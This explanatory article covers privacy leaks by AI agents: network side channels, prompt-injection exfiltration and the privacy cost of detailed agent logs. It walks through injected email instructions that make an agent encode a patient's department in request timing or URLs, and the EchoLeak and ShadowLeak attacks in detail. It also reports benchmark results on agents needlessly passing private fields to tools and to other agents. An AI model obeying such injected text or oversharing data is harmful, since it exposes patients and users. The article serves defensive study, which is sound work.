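# Monitoring AI agents for side-channel leaks and the privacy cost of the logs

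## What a side channel is and what an agent's log contains

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a database, over several steps. It reads and acts on private data, some of which can leak by unplanned routes, such as the size of an encrypted packet, the link the agent opens or the words it passes to a tool. Organisations that run agents look for such leaks, and for deliberate misuse, partly by keeping logs of what the agent read and did.

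A log must be detailed to show a leak, but that detail makes it a second store of the same private data, about both the people who use the agent and others who never did. Some leaks don't appear in even the most detailed log, because the information escapes outside the part of the system that writes it.

### Side channels, covert channels and exfiltration

The vocabulary is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a fault in the program's work, which produces wrong results.

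Lampson sorted the channels through which a program can leak data by their intended purpose. A program can write to storage, such as a file that the program's owner reads later. It can also misuse a legitimate channel such as the bill. The owner must get a copy, so the program can encode a few bits in the amounts. Lampson called the remaining channels covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". His example was the load on a shared computer. The program alternates between heavy computing and reading from disk, and a second program on the same machine detects the pattern from how fast the machine responds. Such a channel is slow and noisy, but with suitable coding it works as long as the program affects the machine at all. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking them was impractical, he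 suggested limiting how much information they could carry.

The term *covert channel* later came to include the storage routes too. The entry for it in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds the conditions that two parties cooperate and that neither exceeds its access rights, so the channel violates no ordinary access control rule.

A side channel is an observable by-product of a system's operation, such as timing, power use or packet size, that reveals information it was not meant to convey. No one has to send the information deliberately. In 1943, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an encrypting teletype produced spikes on an oscilloscope that could be used to work out the decrypted text.

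Exfiltration means moving data to someone not entitled to it, and often it uses a perfectly ordinary channel such as a web request.

In an invented case that illustrates the differences, a hospital's outpatient clinic uses an agent to reschedule appointments. The agent reads patient records, opens the clinic's mailbox and searches the web. An outsider wants to know which department is treating a patient named Tom Hale.

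- **By a side channel.** The outsider watches the encrypted traffic between the hospital and the company that runs the AI model. The text is unreadable, but packet sizes and the gaps between packets are not, and they may differ enough between kinds of session to support a guess.
- **By a covert channel.** The outsider sends the clinic an email containing a prompt injection: instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. They make the agent fetch a bus timetable four times and wait either one second or five between fetches. Three gaps, each short or long, can distinguish 2³ = 8 departments. The outsider owns the timetable page and reads the answer off the server's clock.
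- **By plain exfiltration.** The hidden instructions make the agent open a web address that ends in "hale-oncology". The request arrives at the outsider's server with the secret written in it.

The categories overlap because "exfiltration" describes an outcome and "covert channel" describes a path. Using the pauses between timetable requests to send data to someone not entitled to it is exfiltration through a covert channel. "Side-channel abuse" can serve as an umbrella term for taking or passing information through any of these unintended or misused paths.

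*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) distinguishes among side-channel signals (response length, timing, packet size), explicit exfiltration through web addresses and tool arguments, and "behavioral covert channels", in which an agent's legitimate actions on a website reveal private context without transmitting it. For example, an agent that turns down every morning slot because the patient has dialysis before noon gives the booking site a hint of this kind. Under NIST's definition, however, the hint is a covert channel only if someone has arranged it, and a side channel if the agent is merely doing its job. The difference matters to an investigator because only an arranged signal has a sender, whose instructions may appear in the log.

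### The trace of one session

A trace is the ordered record of the prompts, outputs, tool calls and results in one agent session. Its content is what somebody said or what the agent read, and its metadata is everything else, such as time, size, tool name, destination and account. In the invented session below, a booking clerk, Dana Reyes, asks the hospital agent to find Tom Hale a later appointment because his daughter Ruth has written to the clinic.

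| Field | What it holds in this session | Content or metadata | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and account | Session 8831, account of D. Reyes, 09:14:02 | Metadata | Dana Reyes |
| Agent version | Appointment agent 2.3 | Metadata | Nobody's |
| Standing instructions | Clinic rules; name and extension of the duty manager, Lena Brandt | Content | Lena Brandt |
| Prompt | The clerk's request, naming father and daughter | Content | Dana Reyes, Tom and Ruth Hale |
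| Tool names and times | Mailbox 09:14:05, patient record 09:14:08, oncology calendar 09:14:12, web 09:14:19 | Metadata | Dana Reyes, Tom Hale |
| Tool arguments | A search for Ruth Hale's messages; Tom Hale's patient number; a range of dates | Content | Tom and Ruth Hale |
| Mailbox result | Ruth Hale's email: her father has chemotherapy that week and she is working nights | Content | Tom and Ruth Hale |
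| Record result | Diagnosis, medication, home address | Content | Tom Hale |
| Calendar result | Free slots; the patient booked just before them, Joy Okafor; a note that Dr Amin is on sick leave | Content | Joy Okafor, Dr Amin |
| Model's reasoning | Tom Hale's immunity will be low, so he should come before the waiting room fills | Content | Tom Hale |
| Web destination and size | A bus company's site, 2 kilobytes | Metadata | Tom Hale, indirectly |
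| Full web address | The same request, with the Hales' postcode in the search | Content | Tom Hale |
| Reply | The new date and a draft answer to Ruth Hale | Content | Tom and Ruth Hale |
| Length and duration | 5,200 tokens (word fragments) in, 150 out, 21 seconds | Metadata | Nobody's directly |

Six people appear in this record, and only the clerk used the agent. The others are two patients, a correspondent, a doctor and a manager, and the full email or patient record may well mention more people. Joy Okafor had no connection with the request; her name appears because the calendar returned the neighbouring slot. Dr Amin's sick leave is health data about an employee. The reasoning field contains a statement about Tom Hale's immunity that no doctor wrote and may be wrong.

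Metadata reveals less than content, but it can still expose private information. The tool name "oncology calendar", combined with the time of a known patient's phone call, reveals his department. A web request can contain both metadata and content, because the destination is metadata while the rest of the address can contain anything the agent puts there.

Engineers already build this division into their tools. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces about its own running. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* make the operation's name mandatory and call for the agent's identifier and the token counts, but the standing instructions and messages are "opt-in", so a log contains them only if someone has turned them on. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treat retrieved documents and search text the same way, with a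 warning that search text may be sensitive. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts to include a way to turn capture off, and listed data privacy as the first reason.

The switch turns on several kinds of content at once, though. In the example in OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* attribute list, a single messages field holds the user's question, the arguments of a tool call and the result of that call. A clinic that turns the field on to see what its agent puts into web addresses will also collect Ruth Hale's email unless it filters the field's parts.

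### Checking, recording and keeping

People use "monitoring" for three activities that a designer can choose separately. Checking means a program inspects a request as it happens and allows it, blocks it or raises a flag, which is a detector's mark that a session may involve abuse. Recording means writing the request to a log. Keeping means leaving it there for a retention period before deleting it.

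*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) stresses that real-time monitoring does not require anyone to collect or store activity logs. It gives the example of a messaging service, where a filter can delete a harmful message at once whether or not the service keeps a history of the chat. Some cloud companies were already selling language models with automated checks for abuse but no logging, although one such "no-logging" arrangement still kept logs for 72 hours.

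In the clinic, a check could compare every outgoing web address with the names of the day's patients and block the one that ends in "hale-oncology", without storing anything afterwards. The same check would pass all four timetable requests, because each is harmless on its own and the message is encoded in the time between them. The clinic must record the request times to measure those gaps, and must keep them to notice that the same odd rhythm has appeared in nine sessions since March. It doesn't need to keep the diagnosis or the email for any of this.

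As Chan and colleagues observed, any check can find only problems that it can recognise immediately, so checks suit clear rules, such as limits on tools and permissions, usage caps and bans on leaking sensitive information. Records help investigators who learn of a problem later, and can show them what the checks should look for. Some harms surface long after an agent has stopped running, and investigating them would require logs kept until then. Each step from checking to recording to long-term storage lets investigators find more, but also gives a thief, a curious employee or a court more time to obtain the data.

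### The debate over visibility

The present debate starts with a paper by Chan and colleagues. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and argued that neither regulators nor the public could manage the risks of agents without it. They examined three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier marks a request or message as coming from an agent, and may also identify the particular agent and the people responsible for it. If a request for a timetable carried an identifier, the bus company would know that it came from software. Each measure has more and less intrusive versions, and they wanted the intrusiveness to match the risk.

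They acknowledged two drawbacks, the first of which is the loss of privacy. If agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about the agents comes close to being information about their users. Agents are also easier to watch than people, because one company, the deployer that runs the agent, is involved in everything the agent does. Governments or deployers could abuse that position.

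The other risk is concentration of power, which arises mainly with agents that people run for themselves. To monitor those agents, society would have to rely on the firms that rent out computing power, or on websites and services that refuse agents without an approved identifier. A few firms dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Websites that refused unapproved agents would push users towards certified deployers, who might themselves log too much. Chan and colleagues proposed giving each party only the detail and records its purpose requires, and using voluntary standards to learn where the measures are worthwhile. They did not call for immediate adoption.

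Their treatment of privacy centres on users, though it notes that logs may count as personal data when an agent can open files about identifiable people. One remedy it proposes is a trust through which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. Dana Reyes would have a say in this, but Joy Okafor would not, because the trust represents only users. When agents read mailboxes and records, most of the people in the log may be non-users like Okafor.

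*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that an AI agent's actions are in some respects easier to follow than a human agent's, because developers can design an AI agent to produce detailed records automatically, whereas a human does not write down every step. Visibility is still limited, partly because AI agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

### What logging frameworks record now

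Developers have since made detailed recording easy. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that attaches itself to an existing agent without changes to the agent's code. It wraps the agent's public functions, so that each call produces one record when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. Every record carries an identifier, a precise time, and a trace number that ties it to the rest of the session. The records fall into three groups:

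- operational records, with the function called, a summary of its arguments and result, and how long it took;
- cognitive records, with the model's prompts and answers and whatever reasoning, plans or confidence estimates the package can extract from them;
- contextual records of traffic with outside systems, including web addresses and headers, database queries and the number of rows returned.

For the clinic, the contextual records would show the address ending in "hale-oncology", but they would also put the patient's name and department in the log.

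An agent normally passes the result of a database query back to the model in its next prompt, so a log that includes raw prompts contains the rows themselves, even if its entry for the query records only a row count. AlSayyad and colleagues include raw prompts in their design, but their list of stored fields mentions only excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections, so a clinic adopting the package would need to find out which it stores. The paper presents the package as a foundation for security and accountability, but it reports no test of whether the records help to find a leak and does not discuss privacy or retention.

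AgentTrace records fairly typical data, except that it also tries to capture the model's reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logs commonly hold inputs, outputs, timings and the context of each step, while fewer hold the model's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Missing permissions make exfiltration harder to investigate, because whether a transfer counts as exfiltration depends on who was entitled to the data.

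Other designs log more. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) recommends a session log as complete as the software can make it, including prompts, reasoning, replies and the arguments and results of every tool call. The test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves the entire context before each call to the model, along with every change to the agent's memory and files, without showing the agent that it is being logged. That system runs experiments in temporary workspaces, but in a clinic the same settings would copy a patient's record into the log again at every step while the record remained in the context.

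Some researchers treat traces as sensitive. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of traces for studying why agents fail, uses only predefined tasks and no real users' sessions. The researchers also filtered out possible identifiers and then inspected each trace by hand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that audit logs record the purpose, authority, inputs and outputs of each action, with sensitive inputs redacted. It warns that a complete log is a high-value target because it may contain retrieved personal data and access credentials.

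*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that the agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data. Retaining everything would not supply the missing information, and it could expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need to see them.

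## Leaks to someone watching the network, which an agent's log does not show

An outsider can watch the hospital's encrypted traffic without access to the agent, the mailbox or the log. The outsider could be someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government agency. Three studies published between October 2025 and September 2026 measured how much such an observer can learn.

### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

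Traffic between an agent and a model provider normally travels under TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. TLS scrambles the text with a key that only the two ends hold, but it doesn't disguise how much text there is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as a formula, in which C is a small constant:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

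Anyone who can see a packet can also note when it passed.

This reveals little about a document sent in one piece beyond its length. It reveals more about a language model's reply, because the model generates the reply one token at a time and most services send each token immediately so that the reader doesn't have to wait. The reply therefore travels as a long series of small messages. Suppose the agent's reply contains the tokens "onc", "ology", " on" and " Tuesday", which are 3, 5, 3 and 8 characters long, and C is 100 bytes. The observer sees packets of 103, 105, 103 and 108 bytes and subtracts 100 from each to get the token lengths. The observer can't read the words, but few other phrases fit that sequence of lengths.

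The gaps between packets also reveal information. Some services use shortcuts that produce predictable text faster than surprising text. Agents add longer pauses while a mailbox or calendar responds. When a tool returns a patient record, a longer record also makes the upload to the model larger.

The first well-known attack of this kind used only token lengths. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths back into plausible sentences. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. Later attacks use the whole pattern of traffic, so hiding individual token lengths is not enough to stop them.

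### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 wordings of the question and sent each wording 100 times to each of 28 models. For background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the packets in the encrypted replies and the time between them, and held out 20 of the wordings for testing.

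A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it picks out that are on the topic, and its recall is the share of on-topic conversations that it picks out. Raising one usually lowers the other. McDonald and Bar Or summarised this trade-off with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in their test. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 17, but its table of results supports 13.) The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

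Nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering, a much larger share than on a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 5 to 20%.

The evidence for this projection is thin. The other figures in the same table imply that the test contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means that none of them caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would be a rate of about four in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the real conversations would collect about 21 false ones for each real one, a precision of under 5%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

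However, how rare a topic is depends on where the observer is watching. Oncology might account for one in ten of the clinic's agent sessions. At that ratio, even a classifier with one false alarm in 2,300 would have a precision of 98%, if it worked as well on the clinic's sessions as it did in the laboratory. It might do worse, because the experiment used rewordings of one narrow question in single-question chats, and sessions about oncology appointments vary much more. But the attack kept improving as McDonald and Bar Or added training data, and an observer can combine several sessions from the same person.

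### Recognising the agent and its user

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, an attack that tries to identify which agent a person is using. It targets GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store. An agent that makes images typically sends some text, pauses and then sends a large burst of data. One that searches the web produces a burst when it retrieves pages and another when it summarises them. AgentPrint divides a session into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes going each way in each, and feeds the counts to a neural network.

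The researchers ran scripted sessions with 50 popular GPTs. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When every session came from one of the 50, AgentPrint scored 0.866 if the observer could see both the traffic to ChatGPT and the traffic the session triggered to other sites. It scored 0.824 if the observer could see only the traffic to ChatGPT. Adding sessions from unfamiliar agents lowered these scores to 0.848 and 0.812.

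Traffic from real use would probably be harder to classify. The data included only 428 sessions with unfamiliar agents and 7,311 with the 50 known ones. Zhang and colleagues also wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions, discarded short text-only exchanges, and assumed that the user did nothing else online at the time. AgentPrint often confused agents that only produced text.

They then tried to infer people's occupations from their choice of agents. For simulated workers in jobs where language models are most useful, the right occupational group was among the method's first three guesses 73.9% of the time. This is less impressive given that always guessing managers, clerks and medical workers would have been right for 52% of them. When the simulation covered all occupations, accuracy fell to 58.9%. For 49 real people it was 69.1%, but this was based on which agents they said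 they preferred, not on recorded traffic.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model assess 12,432 GPTs. It judged that using 110 of them would directly reveal a health condition and using another 346 would hint at one, while about 10,000 would reveal or hint at an occupation. An observer interested in health could watch for just those few hundred agents.

### Recognising what a group of agents is doing

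The most recent of the three studies, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), extends the attack to agents that work in teams. Its dataset contains 60,000 exchanges between a user and a model, and 2,838 runs in which two to five agents shared a task. The tasks fell into ten categories, including clinical reasoning, contract analysis and bug fixing. The observer could see the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages the agents sent each other.

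| What the observer guesses | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is replying | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six categories a prompt belongs to, from the reply alone | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten task categories a team is working on | 85–86% | 10% |
| The same, from one agent's traffic | 66.5–78% | 10% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives somewhat higher ones. Where the table shows a range, the result depended on whether the agents all talked to each other or communicated through a central planner. A classifier's score fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other, so an observer would need to know, or guess, how a team is organised.

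The size of the data the agents sent to the model was among the best clues to the task. Timing was also a clue. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about size, the classifier still identified the task in 54 to 59% of cases.

The experiment's conditions favoured the observer. Every session belonged to a category the classifier had seen in training, and the observer knew when each session began and ended. The researchers ran the models on their own server and captured the team traffic inside the machine, so the traffic had none of the delays of a real network. The study did not test whether an observer could find a rare task among thousands of others, which would be harder.

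### What the log can and cannot contribute

A passive observer copies packets as they go by, without sending, changing or delaying anything, so the agent's work and its trace are the same whether or not someone is watching. The packet sizes of an ordinary session would not stand out in a log, unlike the address ending in "hale-oncology" or other leaks through an agent's actions on the web.

More logging therefore cannot detect this leak. Recording Tom Hale's diagnosis, or keeping the clinic's traces for ten years instead of ten days, would not show whether anyone had watched the network traffic. A hospital that logs prompts because of network observers reduces patients' privacy for no benefit. Limiting outgoing messages doesn't help either, because the leak comes from the agent's normal exchange with the model.

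The hospital can still measure its exposure. It could run the agent on invented patients, record the encrypted traffic and test whether a classifier can tell the departments apart. It could build on the code that McDonald and Bar Or published, or on the code and data from Pouryousef and colleagues. Repeating the test after each change to the agent or provider would show whether the defences still work.

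### Padding, batching and delay

Preventing these leaks means making different sessions look more alike to someone watching the network. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. They measured padding on live traffic and simulated the other two on traffic they had already recorded. All the figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft in the padding test and by OpenAI in the other two.

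| Defence | How it works | Attack score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds a string of random length to each streamed token | 97.5% → 92.9% | Extra data |
| Batching | Sends five tokens together, so the observer sees fewer sizes and gaps | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
| Packet injection | Mixes fake packets in with the real ones | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

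Batching was unusually ineffective at protecting GPT-4o mini, and the researchers could not explain why. For most of the other models they tested, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk. Batches of about that size do not guarantee protection, though, because the attack still scored about 99% on two Alibaba models that already sent between four and five tokens at a time.

McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk. That is plausible for an observer searching a country's traffic for a rare topic. Their projections include an unpadded model with a score of 93.4%, close to the result with padding. For that model, if one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, an observer who caught a fifth of those conversations would have a precision of only 1.5%. If one in ten were on the topic, the same error rate would give a precision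 of 94%. Padding may therefore protect someone who asks a public chatbot an unusual question much better than it protects a patient of a clinic with eight departments.

Padding the replies also leaves the requests unchanged, so the upload still grows with the length of the patient record. The pauses for tool calls remain visible too.

Random delay is meant to obscure the timing. *Whisper Leak* did not test it, but *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines it for a related leak, in which customers who share a server time its responses to learn whether someone else has recently sent the same text. There, the delays had to be many times longer than the difference they were hiding. An observer can average out the random variation. Delays that vary by about 20 milliseconds hide a small difference in a single gap between tokens, but averaging over 100 gaps reduces the uncertainty to about 2 milliseconds.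 A streamed reply of 200 tokens has about 200 gaps, so someone watching the network could probably do this with a single reply. An average delay of 20 milliseconds per token would also make that reply four seconds slower, and an agent may need many replies to finish one task.

Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate protects much better, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the service. An option with less overhead for agents is to turn off streaming for steps that nobody reads as they happen. The observer would then see roughly the total size and duration of each reply. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the total volume of a reply identified the prompt's category only 37% of the time, compared with 67% for the full pattern. Knowing the duration as well would help the observer somewhat, so turning off streaming would reduce accuracy by less than the difference between these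 figures.

Providers have adopted these defences unevenly. McDonald and Bar Or began warning them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October; OpenAI and Microsoft used forms of random padding. By November, some other providers had declined to act and several had not replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably to send fewer messages rather than to protect privacy. All of *Whisper Leak*'s attack results predate the fixes, so a buyer should ask a provider which defence it uses now and whether that covers requests as well as replies.

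### Defenders who watch the same traffic

An employer can also use traffic patterns to look for "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. If AgentPrint can tell a diagnostic agent from a coding agent, a hospital's security team could in principle use the same method to find an unapproved agent that handles patient records.

Canale and Soulis considered traffic analysis but decided against it. It needs a recording point on the network and a trained model for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probability, without naming the program or user responsible. They also objected that inferring topics from traffic comes too close to reading the content. Their tool, Agent Detector, runs on each Windows computer and checks which programs are connected to known AI services, which of those programs also run commands, and which AI tools are installed. It doesn't read prompts or files.

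Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agents that contacted ordinary services instead of AI models. Two simple rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged all three copies. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found all 12 agents in most runs. But the test used a single computer, and Canale and Soulis had corrected the tool after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. When an agent connected only intermittently, the tool detected it in just one scan out of three.

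Even this more restrained method records private activity. Agent Detector scans every hour and reports which tools each user has installed or recently run. It also shows users of unapproved tools a notice and stores their acknowledgement under their identity. Suppose Dana Reyes runs a fertility-advice agent on her work laptop during lunch. The hospital wants to know whether unapproved software is handling patient data, but a detector that names the agent would also reveal something about her health. Traffic analysis could reveal the same thing if she used the agent on her personal phone over the hospital's Wi-Fi. The hospital has no software on that phone, and she may not expect it to be monitored.

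## Leaks through the agent's own actions and messages, which a log can show

The leaks below can appear in the agent's trace because the information gets out through something the agent did, such as calling a tool, writing to another agent or choosing an option on a web page. Someone who watches the network leaves no mark there. Whether an investigator can recognise a leak in the trace depends on which fields the log keeps and, for some leaks, on what the investigator already knows about the patient.

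### Private facts in tool-call arguments

A tool-call argument is the text or data that an agent passes to a tool with its request. Suppose the hospital agent books a taxi for Tom Hale through an outside company. The company needs his name, address and pick-up time, but its booking tool also has a notes field, which the agent fills with "chemotherapy patient, no shared cars". The taxi company now knows why he goes to hospital, although no one attacked the agent and the note may be helpful.

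*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how often agents overshare. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario gives the agent a store of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Two specialists rated every field, and a field counted as necessary only if both judged it at least probably required. A run counts as a leak if any other field appears in a channel.

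The benchmark distinguishes seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. The main experiment covered only outputs, messages and memory. The researchers tested tool arguments and logs on a sample of 100 scenarios with each of five models. Agents passed unnecessary private data to tools in 62% of the scenarios with GPT-4o mini and 86% with Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three models fell in between. All five models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

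An investigator needs the call's arguments to see the note to the taxi company. The metadata shows only that the agent called the company at 09:15, which was its job.

Software that searches the arguments must then recognise a private fact in whatever words the agent used. AgentLeak's detector does this in three tiers:

- The first tier searches for unique marker strings that the researchers planted in the private data.
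- The second looks for fixed formats, such as social security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes.
- The third uses a language model to judge whether a passage reveals a private field in other words, for example "is being treated for diabetes" instead of a code.

On 1,000 test passages, the language model missed 7.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages. In the paper's breakdown, the three tiers caught 18, 24 and 184 leaks, so about four in five needed the language model. That breakdown covers only 226 leaks, though more than 3,000 runs leaked. A clinic could plant markers in test records but not in the records of real patients like Tom Hale, so for them it would depend mainly on a program that reads the content.

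The log can also hold facts that the agent never sent to anyone. In the sample of 100 scenarios, private data reached the logs more often than the tools (85% versus 74% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The logs included the model's reasoning, which mentioned private facts even when the agent left them out of the tool call.

### Messages and shared memory between agents

When several agents share a task, one might read Tom Hale's record and ask another to find him a free appointment. The second agent needs only his name and some possible dates, but the first may forward the whole record. El Yagoubi and colleagues found this in a real healthcare system, where the appointment confirmation showed no leak but the message between the agents contained the patient's complete medical record.

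In their main experiment, a single agent and a pair of agents each attempted every scenario with each of the five models. Excluding 21 failed runs left 4,979 paired results.

| Where unnecessary private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output of the single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of the pair | 27.2% |
| Messages within the pair | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the pair | 46.7% |
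| At least one of the pair's three channels | 68.9% |

The pair's final outputs revealed less than the single agent's, but its internal messages leaked enough that the pair revealed more overall. In 41.7% of runs, private data appeared in a message or the memory but not in the final output. This figure is a share of all runs, although the paper presents it as the share of violations that an audit of final outputs would miss. Because 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, such an audit would miss about three in five leaking runs.

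Messages leaked about as often in runs without an attack (69.3%) as in runs with one (66 to 71%). In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was 28 to 35%. The paper attributes this difference to attacks, but its main results rule that out, so the rate probably depends heavily on the tasks and prompts.

These figures count needless sharing within a system, whether or not an outsider sees the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from an actual disclosure. They treat it as a failure of data minimisation, the principle that a system should use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. The sharing is more serious if another company runs the second agent or many employees can read the messages.

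An investigator would need the text of the messages and of anything the agents wrote to memory. In the experiment, every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so checking memory too would have found no more leaking runs. That might change if memory persisted between sessions. An agent handling Joy Okafor's appointment could then read a note about Tom Hale, and the investigator would have to link the two sessions to find out where the note came from.

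Filters on the final output don't stop leaks in internal messages. In a separate test of defences, one such filter reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. The researchers also built an interceptor that removes unnecessary fields from messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The interceptor relied on the benchmark's lists of which fields were private and which ones each task needed, and a hospital would have to write those lists itself.

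### Web requests triggered by prompt injection

The best-documented leak through prompt injection in a real product is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The security company Aim Security discovered it, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the data path from public material:

1. The outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text.
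2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts an image link in its answer. The image's address contains private text from the documents.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically and so sends out the address without a click.
5. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the address from the outsider's server and thereby delivers the text.

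Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites the program could load images from. The attack got past all three, and the employee saw only what looked like a broken image.

A log of Copilot's tool calls would not contain the final request, because the employee's own program made it. The network records would show a Microsoft service as the destination, so a rule that flags unfamiliar destinations would have let the request through. An investigator would need the request's full address or the text of Copilot's answer before the program turned the link into an image. To find the sender, the investigator would also need a record of which emails Copilot had retrieved, because Copilot had instructions not to mention the email.

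Aim Security reported the problem privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers, and the details became public in June. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

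Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stripping certain links and images from outside emails and adding options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. They also compared possible defences, but ran no experiments. They predicted that strict limits on where the program can load images from would stop this kind of leak, and that detectors that scan outgoing traffic for personal data would fail. They still recommended logging prompts, sources and outgoing requests so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

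Sometimes the customer does not have the relevant record. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and open a web address containing that data. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The request left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and device records could lack any sign of it, leaving the customer with nothing to investigate unless the provider shares its own log.

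Newer models appear to resist the simplest versions of this attack. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* reports 4,216 trials in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were given standard injected instructions to steal data. Only 0.38% of the attacks succeeded. However, an attack counted as a success only if the complete secret arrived word for word. An attacker who tailored the instructions to one product, as Aim Security did, might do better.

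### Choices that depend on a secret

An agent's choices can also reveal a secret, as when an agent turned down every morning slot because of a patient's dialysis. Suppose the taxi company's website offers drop-off points at the main entrance, which would do for any patient, and at the oncology unit, the dialysis unit and the fracture clinic. If the agent picks the oncology unit because it has read Tom Hale's record, the taxi company can guess why he is going to hospital.

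Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, give a formal condition for a leak of this kind. S is the secret, O is the action that the website observes, and V is everything else the website already knows. A behavioural side channel exists if, for some action o and two possible secrets s and s′,

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

In words, the secret changes how likely the agent is to take some action, even after allowing for the information the website already has. An agent that always chooses the main entrance does not meet this condition, and neither does one that picks a drop-off point at random. The condition also fails if the taxi company works only for the oncology unit, because V then determines S and the company learns nothing new from the agent's choice.

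To test for such channels, the researchers built 20 scenarios with 100 tasks. In each task, the agent first reads a private fact on one website, such as the user's job in a staff directory. It then visits a second website that offers resources for clinicians, developers or educators, plus a general collection. The agent can complete the task with any of these options. The user has told the agent not to share personal details or information about other accounts with any website, and neither website contains hidden instructions.

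An agent might pick the clinicians' page for reasons unrelated to the secret, so the researchers also ran "cold" sessions, in which the agent visited the second website without having seen the first. Their leakage score is the percentage of sessions in which the agent chose the option matching the secret, minus the percentage of cold sessions in which it chose the same option. They gave the agent each possible secret in turn and shuffled the options, so that a preference for one label or position would not be mistaken for a leak.

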